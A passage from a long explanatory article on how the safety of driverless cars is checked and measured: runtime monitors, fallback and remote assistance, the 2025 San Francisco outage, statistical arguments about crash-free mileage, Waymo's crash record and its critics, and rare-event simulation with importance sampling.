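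Suppose that every obstacle that matters covers exactly six cells, because the car can pass over anything smaller. Checking whether an obstacle is detected in at least one cell would then always give the same answer as checking for at least six if perception were perfect, but the two checks give very different answers when it is imperfect.

| Cells that must report an obstacle | Needless alarms on an empty road | Real obstacles detected |
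|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | over 99.999% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells instead of one reduces the rate of needless alarms sixteenfold from 20%, and still detects about as many obstacles. Given the highest acceptable rate of wrongly starting the manoeuvre, Fränzle and Hein's method searches for the equivalent condition that most often allows the manoeuvre when it is justified. They had no experimental results when they published it.

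For a condition such as "the oncoming lane is clear", the dangerous error is failing to detect something in the lane. According to the same table, it is then safer to require only a few reports to block the manoeuvre. If one report is enough, the car almost never swerves into something, but it also refuses to swerve 96.5% of the time when the lane is empty.

The method's large gains depend on errors in neighbouring cells being independent, and Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that in practice they are not. If a dark surface makes perception miss all six cells together, counting cells doesn't help. The method also needs a true fact about the world, here the minimum size of a dangerous obstacle. A chain across a driveway might fill only two or three cells, so a rule that requires six would ignore it even if perception detected it perfectly. The method is still valuable because it lets engineers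 improve a decision without improving the network.

### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A checker can test the sensor data as well as the path. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs estimates how much the current scene differs from the training data, often by comparing the network's internal activations for the current image with those for training images. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the car slows down, asks for help or begins a fallback manoeuvre.

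This threshold has the same trade-off as the one for braking. Unfamiliar scenes are rare, so even a monitor that flagged 1% of ordinary scenes would raise mostly false alarms. If each flag stopped the car, the monitor would cause far more trouble than it prevented.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) combines such a monitor with a planner that always keeps a fallback plan available. This plan must end in a state where the vehicle can stay safe without full knowledge of its own position and motion. In simulation, the monitor needed little calibration data, but it sometimes triggered the fallback when the vehicle would have been safe anyway. The design had no way to return to normal operation after a fallback.

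The more recent tests are only partly encouraging. Beemelmanns and colleagues improved calibration only slightly, and Peper and colleagues needed many recorded runs to recognise a changed environment. A car has to recognise a single strange scene within a second or so, which is much harder.

Unfamiliarity also doesn't reliably indicate danger. A person in a carnival costume may be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to avoid, while a road closed by a few cones looks much like an open one. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Zoox recalled more than 100 vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency. A useful monitor would have to flag the smoke without flagging every exhaust plume.

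### When stopping is not safe

When its planned path is rejected or the scene is unfamiliar, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre to bring it to what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* describes the requirement as reaching such a state within a limited time while staying safe throughout. The difficulty is computing, while driving, a path that the car can follow even if it is damaged or cannot interpret the scene.

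The right manoeuvre depends on what has gone wrong and where. Stopping immediately is dangerous on a railway crossing or in a fast freeway lane. Pulling over is usually better, but it was the wrong response when a woman was under Cruise's car. A fault can also make many cars stop at once. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the road.

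Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that waits for remote help in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. The distinction matters because Level 4 means that the car can reach safety without a person's help.

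Smith was writing about the events of 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the answer. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

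Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on after over 96% of those stops, and staff manually retrieved them after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

The delays still did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stationary Waymo car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters sent to the substation had to move another Waymo car before more crews could get through. City dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

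Waiting for confirmation at a dark junction was cautious for any one car, but it became a hazard when hundreds of cars did it on the same evening. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent failure of the cars' software. That assessment is fair but incomplete, because the software was designed to make cars wait in the road for an answer.

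### What remote agents can and cannot do

The outage overwhelmed Waymo's small group of remote agents. In February 2026, the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43, which is enough only when few cars need help at once.

Suppose 800 cars are driving in an area with a power cut, and each reaches a dark traffic signal every two minutes of driving. Seventy remote agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. If the cars ask for help at 30% of signals, they send about 110 requests a minute, and the agents keep up. If they ask at every signal, a queue builds until each car waits nearly four minutes for every two minutes of driving. A moderate increase in how often the cars ask can therefore overload the agents and cause a traffic jam.

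The outage was also the kind of shared cause that invalidates the redundancy calculation. It increased the need for remote help and may have weakened the connection used to provide it. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource attributed some delays to the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity".

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes the company's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars in a marked area no longer need to send requests about dark signals. This should prevent the same queue, but it removes a human check at junctions where the lights have failed. Whether that is safer depends on how often agents were correcting real mistakes, which Waymo has not published.

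The main public source on remote assistance is an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. All seven, including the driverless-truck operator Aurora (2026), replied with letters that describe several kinds of help. Waymo's agents have tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Motional's agents approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, but the share fell to about 6% after the company improved its software. Tesla goes further than the others by letting staff steer a car directly, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph, though they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less.

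None of the seven companies disclosed how often its cars get help, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Without the numbers, nobody outside Waymo can tell how much of its safety record depends on that help.

Waymo's remote agents reply in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they take to look and respond. That is too slow to prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo does not intend remote assistance for that purpose. The report gives more attention to transmission delays, which averaged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300 one way. Waymo's were about 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 to those in the Philippines. The agents in the Philippines make up half its remote staff and need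 a local driving licence but not an American one. The extra tenth of a second matters little when a reply takes several seconds. Knowledge of American road rules matters more, but an agent based in Michigan still wrongly told a car in Austin that it was not facing an active school bus.

All seven companies assured the senator that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. This is credible when an agent suggests a path, because the car can check for itself whether a cyclist is in the way. Waymo's reply gives the example of a car that waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route. But remote agents are least reliable as a safeguard when the car depends on them for a fact, such as whether a bus has its signals on. The car asks because it is unsure, so it may have no better evidence with which to reject a wrong answer.

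### Restricting where the car may drive

The last resort is to keep the car away from situations it handles badly. Reducing its exposure to a hazard by 99% prevents as much harm as making it 100 times better at handling the hazard, and does not require engineers to prove anything about perception.

A restriction works best when the car can reliably tell where it applies. Freeways are marked on the map, so California's November 2026 freeway ban reliably keeps Waymo's driverless cars away from closed freeway lanes. The ban also left Waymo able to run a large service. The company told CBS News that it was still serving over half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. The limits Waymo set after one of its cars entered floodwater are weaker, because they depend on predicting which roads will flood.

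A freeway ban also moves some risk to city streets. Trips that avoid the freeway pass more junctions and pedestrians, and can still meet lane closures and emergency scenes. Collisions on city streets are usually slower, so the ban may well be worthwhile, but that has to be measured.

Temporary restrictions have to reach the cars in time and leave them a route out of the restricted area. During the San Francisco outage, the city sent companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. telling them to keep their cars away from a fire near Grant Avenue, but a Waymo car blocked the street and delayed a fire crew. A dispatcher called Waymo at 5:43 to have the car removed and was still on hold ten minutes later, according to SFMTA.

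## How much driving it takes to show that a car is safe

Nobody can calculate in advance how much risk a checker, a remote agent or a freeway ban removes, so the most direct evidence of a car's safety is how often it crashes. Serious crashes are rare and deaths are rarer, so measuring their rates takes a great deal of driving.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of being involved in a death in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*Fn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the car's true rate is below *F*, an assessor needs enough miles that a car with rate *F* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of such a clean record. Setting e^(−*Fn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives

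*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the car must go without a death for three times the average distance that human drivers travel per death.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. Waymo's fleet now drives 3.90 million miles a week, which adds up to 275 million miles in about 16 months. But those cars are already carrying paying passengers, so the evidence comes after the release it was supposed to justify.

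The 95% confidence level means that a car no safer than the average human driver would have had at most a 5% chance of such a record, not that the car has a 95% probability of being safer.

A record with no deaths is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a car must drive to show a modest improvement when some deaths do occur. If *h* is the human rate and *c* is the car's, then

*n* = *c* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *c*))².

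Here 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. For a car 20% safer than human drivers, *n* is more than 11 billion miles, or 56 years at Waymo's current pace. A car that is 80% safer would need only about 580 million miles, based on an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable for very small numbers of deaths.

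The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) it has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the formula gives 224 million miles, compared with 275 million at the 2013 rate.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers, which it derives from state police records and mileage data.

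The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the types of road it uses, excluding freeways. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights each part of a city by the share of its own driving done there. It then corrects for unreported crashes, because a federal study estimated that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 raises the human injury-crash rate by 47%. Without that correction, Waymo's injury-crash rate would still be about 74% below the human rate, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

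A company's record counts every crash its cars are in, so it should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Using crashes per mile would understate the human rate by nearly half.

The table gives the results. The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages, and the 95% intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

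| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. Waymo has enough data to rule it out for all three outcomes on city streets when its cities are combined, but not in every city separately. Waymo (2026), an update, covers 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. At the human crash rate, 1.2 serious crashes would be expected over that distance, and Waymo had none. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time, so the "100% reduction" in Waymo's Atlanta figures is very weak evidence that its cars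 are safer there.

Waymo publishes no separate death rate because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At national rates, human drivers would average three or four deaths in 271 million miles, so a record without a death would only just have met the RAND threshold, and Waymo's record includes at least one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot. The collision threw him into the path of another car, and he died in hospital.

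If that were the only death, the 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate. The comparison is also rough because the national figure includes freeways and country roads, and counts each death once no matter how many vehicles were involved.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's own researchers wrote the main studies, and Waymo chose the outcomes, the benchmark and the methods, although it publishes the underlying data and journals have reviewed the methods. The early studies also relied on few crashes. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, but the Waymo rate was based on only three crashes in 7.1 million miles.

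The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS excluded incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, which left 64 crashes, and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. But the overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher on a small sample. These figures don't contradict each other, because the measures and periods differ, but they show how much the result depends on which crashes are counted.

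**The average driver is an easy benchmark to beat**, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone, and people in old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the results might look less impressive against new cars with modern safety features. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, tested this using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, so newer cars account for little of the gap. There is no similar benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

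**Many of the cars are empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash.** In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes in the federal data involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag-deployment rate is also 82% below the benchmark. Empty cars may lower the injury figures, but they can't explain a similar fall in airbag deployments.

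**Waymo picks its roads.** Weighting by location answers much of this objection, but it doesn't account for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the omission could make Waymo look either safer or less safe relative to human drivers, depending on when its cars drive. Waymo can also withdraw its cars from roads that may flood, while many human drivers keep driving. This is a legitimate way to be safe, but it means Waymo's record applies only to the conditions in which it chooses to drive.

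The clearest gap is on freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a useful comparison with human drivers, so it compares them on surface streets only. Its 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore has little bearing on whether California was right to bar its cars from freeways.

**Other drivers cause most of the crashes.** Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The newsletter Understanding AI examined reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, and in another 24, someone hit it from a different direction. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo car that hit another road user and was plausibly at fault. The car braked from 17 to 6 mph before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica.

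Hard or unexpected braking can cause a rear-end collision even when the driver behind is legally to blame. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human benchmark, but its front-to-rear ones are only 48% below. Braking may explain part of that gap, but a car can also do less to avoid being hit from behind, which would produce the same pattern. Jang found that driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times a vehicle ran into them.

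Each company, including Waymo, writes the crash descriptions that outsiders use to judge fault. Jang used a language model to classify such descriptions and told it to consider only which parts of the vehicles had touched. According to separately recorded contact points, the driverless car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Its errors followed the companies' wording, which may also influence human readers.

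The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records also omit human-driven cars that weren't touched. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto US Route 101, where it was not approved to drive, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Driverless cars may be more likely than people to stop in such places, and leaving out these crashes for both groups would hide that difference.

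**Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash**, such as running a red light or passing a school bus's stop arm. Scripps News reports that a CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which driverless taxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including passing within inches of pedestrians who were crossing lawfully. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated and said that the overwhelming majority of rides were uneventful. Both claims may be true, but neither gives a rate per mile, and nobody has counted the same mistakes by human drivers in the same way.

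Harmless incidents are weak evidence that the behaviour is safe. If cars enter closed freeway lanes 30 times without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision could still be as high as one in ten per entry, by the zero-failure formula. Rule violations happen more often than serious crashes, so counting them could reveal a fault sooner.

### Tesla, Zoox and the missing miles

American companies must report crashes to the federal government, but not the miles they drive or how many of those miles a person supervised. When IIHS did its study, only Waymo had published driverless mileage that IIHS could use. IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles but could not calculate a crash rate.

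According to Understanding AI, Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Tesla redacts most of the important details from its crash reports, including the description of what happened. The months without crashes are hard to interpret without the mileage. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so zero crashes in 800,000 miles would be good evidence that Tesla's cars crash less often, but zero in 100,000 miles would be unremarkable. Tesla has announced some mileage, such as the 558,000 miles of its best week, but a fair comparison needs miles from the same dates, places and level of supervision as the crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built driverless taxi, one day after its launch in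 Austin.

Zoox reported five injury crashes between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some of them with a test driver on board. In one, a Zoox car braked for an oncoming vehicle that had accelerated abruptly, and the vehicle behind hit the Zoox car. In another, an SUV hit a Zoox car that was changing lanes, and it is unclear from the report who cut off whom. The number of crashes can't be judged without the number of miles driven, since five would be a poor record over half a million miles but a good one over ten million.

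Researchers can also misread the federal files. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "None" can miss Cruise's driverless crashes. Jang found that this search returned 455 Waymo crashes and one other for 2021 to 2024. Towing is also a poor measure of damage. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159, probably because companies collect any car that can't resume driving itself.

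Even less is known about driverless taxis in China. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its taxis had traveled over 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

### When the software changes

The zero-failure formula assumes that *F* stays the same for all *n* miles. But a self-driving car's software changes repeatedly over hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes the vehicle does too. In October 2026, Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle was joining the fleet. Under a strict reading of the formula, the count would restart with every change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes nearly that position. It requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same software version, and it treats data from older versions as probably unusable for learned components, because engineers can't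 explain how those components behave.

Waymo pools its miles across releases and argues that splitting them up would leave too few for each release. It also points out that most of the miles are recent, with more than a third of the total dating from the first half of 2026. Researchers have long pooled data this way to measure the benefit of features such as automatic emergency braking.

Pooling is a reasonable way to estimate how much good the service has done so far, but a poor way to detect a bad release. Suppose new software made serious crashes ten times as frequent as Waymo's average. Over four weeks, the fleet would have about 1.7 such crashes instead of 0.17, and the pooled reduction would fall only from 95% to about 92%. The release that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses caused no known collisions, so it would not have changed the figure.

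A new release can build up its own record, and it can do so quickly for common outcomes. The table applies the formula at 95% confidence to a release installed on Waymo's whole fleet.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time at 3.90 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Serious-injury or fatal crash | 0.21 | 14 million | Under 4 weeks |
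| Death (national rate, 2013) | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

These are minimum distances, because any crash lengthens them. Even so, they show that safety has become much easier to demonstrate since 2016 for everything except deaths. EVwire (2026) puts the number of serious crashes Waymo had avoided at 45 by the end of March, and the total reached 55 by the end of June. The published percentages imply that the number of serious crashes Waymo actually had stayed at three. So Waymo drove about 50 million miles that quarter without a serious crash, while human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. That quarter alone is enough to show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's serious-crash rate is at least 70% below the human rate.

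Installing untested software on every car is dangerous. A company can start with a few cars and add more as the miles accumulate, so that a bad release does less harm before anyone notices. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version, in which each expansion depends on a cautious estimate of the chance that the next stretch of driving will be free of failures. But testing on fewer cars takes longer. On a tenth of Waymo's fleet, a release would need about 36 weeks to cover 14 million miles.

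### Carrying old evidence forward

A Bayesian approach is a compromise between counting all the old miles and counting none. It starts with a stated degree of confidence and updates it as evidence arrives. Zhao, Salako and colleagues developed a conservative version for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

Suppose that before any road driving, an assessor is 90% confident that a car has met its design goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate. That confidence might come from verifying a simple backup system. The assessor doesn't have to say how the other 10% is distributed among higher death rates. The method assumes the worst case, in which a car that missed its goal has a death rate just above the human one, because such a car is the hardest to tell from a safe one.

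The odds that the car is safe therefore start at 9 to 1. If *F* is the human rate and *G* the design goal, *n* miles without a death multiply those odds by e^((*F* − *G*)*n*). For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so

*n* = ln(19/9) / (*F* − *G*) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the RAND figure. But if the assessor starts only 10% confident, the odds are 1 to 9, and the same calculation gives 476 million miles. The method makes the role of earlier evidence explicit, though someone still has to justify the starting confidence.

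A single death can undo most of the advantage. With the same 90% starting confidence, showing that the death rate is below 0.412 per 100 million miles takes about 186 million miles without a death, but 3.9 billion miles with one. After a death, the worst-case assumption is that a car that met its goal would be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever be involved in a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car did not meet its goal.

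Zhao and colleagues then ask what happens when a new version replaces one that has driven 69 million miles without a death. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

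A doubt of 1% requires five weeks of driving by Waymo's whole fleet, and a doubt of 20% requires ten months. Ten months of driving is more than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch. This seemingly absurd result arises because the calculation counts only the new version's resemblance to the old one, not its own design and testing. An assessor who has direct evidence about the new version should include it.

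A longer record for the old version can even make the new one harder to approve. If the old version drives a very long distance without a death, it may have been exceptionally safe, and the assessor's remaining doubt is whether the new one is too. In the worst case, more miles driven by the old version strengthen the evidence that it was exceptional without providing any evidence about the new one.

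*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its example, an assessor who is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous can count 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios as only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Weather statistics can help support the claim about summer, but a similar claim about retrained software would be harder to support.

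Miles driven on earlier software are therefore useful roughly in proportion to the evidence that a change did no harm. Waymo presumably believed that the release that led its cars past school buses had done no harm, and for most of their driving it may have been right. A release can seem no worse overall even though one behaviour has become much worse, especially if that behaviour matters only once in a million miles. Developers need to find such changes before the cars are on the road, which is why they rely so heavily on simulating rare events.

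## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can put a self-driving car through a dangerous encounter thousands of times without hurting anyone, and engineers can repeat the test after every software change. But they first have to decide which encounters to simulate, and some of the most important may never have happened to any of their cars.

### Kinds of rare situation

A rare situation may occur less than once in a million miles of driving, but for a learned model, its rarity in the training data matters more. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman therefore counts anything under-represented in that data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or construction zones.

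Engineers already know about some rare situations, such as a flooded road or a car driving the wrong way. They can build these in a simulator and test them directly.

Others are unusual combinations of ordinary things. In one of Koopman's examples, a person stands with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the pole is loose, the person is a construction worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Perception could label the person, the pole and the sign correctly in both cases, and the planner could still work from a wrong interpretation of the scene. There are too many such combinations to list by hand, since 50 ordinary features already make 19,600 groups of three, but a program can search them if the simulator contains the features.

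Simulation is cheap and easy to scale up, but it tests only situations that people have thought of, as Koopman (2018) warned in the slides *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Cruise's engineers, for example, had evidently not planned for another vehicle throwing a pedestrian into their car's path and leaving her under the car.

### The heavy tail

The same slides explain why fixing each surprise as it turns up may not be enough. If a car meets one unsafe surprise per million miles, a billion miles of testing will turn up about 1,000 of them, but the benefit of fixing those depends on how many kinds of surprise exist.

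| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met in a billion miles | All of them, about ten times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles per surprise after the fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are many kinds of rare failure, fixing about 1,000 faults makes the car hardly any safer. Encountering just half of the kinds would take about 69 billion miles of driving, or some 340 years at the current pace of Waymo's fleet. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because events that are individually negligible add up to a large share of the risk.

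A developer could estimate from its own records which case it is in. The standard Good–Turing method estimates the rate of new kinds of surprise by dividing the number of kinds met exactly once by the miles driven. With many kinds, the car will have met about 990 of them exactly once in a billion miles, so it will still meet about 0.99 new kinds per million miles. With few kinds, the estimate is almost certainly zero. It is hard to decide when two surprises are of the same kind, and a different rule for grouping them gives a different estimate.

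The argument depends on the real shape of the tail, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. The argument also relies on the assumption that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Retraining on people in yellow raincoats may help with orange ones too, so a single fix could remove many kinds. A fix may also fail. Koopman cites a Wired report that a school district tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that the remaining surprises seldom injure anyone badly where its cars drive. But new kinds of trouble, such as closed freeway lanes, were still appearing after nearly 200 million driverless miles.

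Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the main problem is that dangerous events are rare and driving involves a vast number of variables, so most of the data contain very little information about those events. They consider the shape of the distribution's tail inessential. If one recorded moment in a million is informative, the others mostly add noise to each training step. Under Liu and Feng's assumptions, these uninformative moments make the variance of the step at least a million times what it would be if the calculation ignored them. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car provides fewer dangerous events to learn from.

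Koopman's argument is mainly about surprises that nobody has listed, which a faster simulator does little to reveal. The curse of rarity applies even to a single well-known danger, where better simulation can help a lot.

### Why random simulation is slow

The simplest method is to simulate random traffic in which each situation occurs as often as it does on real roads, and count how often the car fails. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues for estimating the probability of an unsafe outcome in ordinary traffic instead of trying to prove that a car is correct.

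If each run fails with probability μ, then *N* runs produce about *N*μ failures, and chance makes that count vary by roughly its square root. The relative error is therefore about

1 / √(*N*μ).

Estimating a failure probability with a relative error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, that takes 100 million runs, and an error of 1% takes 10 billion. If each run covers 20 seconds and the simulator works at real-time speed, 100 million runs would take one computer 63 years, or a thousand computers 23 days. A large company could run that many occasionally, but not after every software change. If the car fails once in a billion runs, an estimate with 10% error would take the thousand computers 63 years.

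### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than on the road, and then corrects for the difference. Let *x* stand for everything random in a run, *p*(*x*) for its probability on the road and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the simulator. Let *F*(*x*) be 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not. The true failure probability is

μ = Σ *p*(*x*) *F*(*x*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *F*(*x*).

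The last expression is an average over runs drawn from *q*. Engineers can therefore draw *N* runs from *q* and calculate

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *F*(*x*_i) × *p*(*x*_i)/*q*(*x*_i).

Each run has weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), so if the simulator makes a failure 5,000 times as common as it really is, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van in one of 10,000 drives past it, and the car hits one in 100 of these pedestrians. The true collision probability is one in a million, though the engineers don't know that yet. They set the simulator so that the pedestrian steps out in half the runs, which gives those runs a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, the pedestrian steps out about 10,000 times, and the car hits the pedestrian in about 100 of those runs. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one in a million. With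 100 collisions, the relative error is again about 10%, but the engineers needed only 1/5,000 as many runs.

The ideal *q* would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every run would then have a weight of exactly μ, so one run would be enough to estimate μ. Nobody can construct this *q* without already knowing μ, but adaptive methods try to get close to it.

### When the sampling misses a failure

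Suppose the same car also hits cyclists who fall in front of it, which adds two collisions per million drives. If the simulator never makes a cyclist fall, the estimate settles at one collision per million drives, a third of the true rate, and more runs only narrow the margin of error around that wrong value.

Including falls but making them too rare is hardly better. If a cyclist fell in one of every 100,000 real drives but only one of every million simulated ones, most batches of 20,000 runs would contain no fall, so the estimate would usually be too low. But a single collision with a cyclist would have a weight of 10, as much as 50,000 pedestrian collisions, and would raise the estimate about 500-fold. Engineers can limit every weight to 2 by drawing half of all runs from ordinary traffic, but those runs find the missing failure no faster than plain simulation would.

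*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that produced this error. Testers don't know in advance where a car will fail, so they often choose *q* by studying a simple stand-in for the car. In this experiment, the stand-in drove more cautiously than the car under test. The resulting traffic may have left out situations that were dangerous only for the less cautious car, and the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate.

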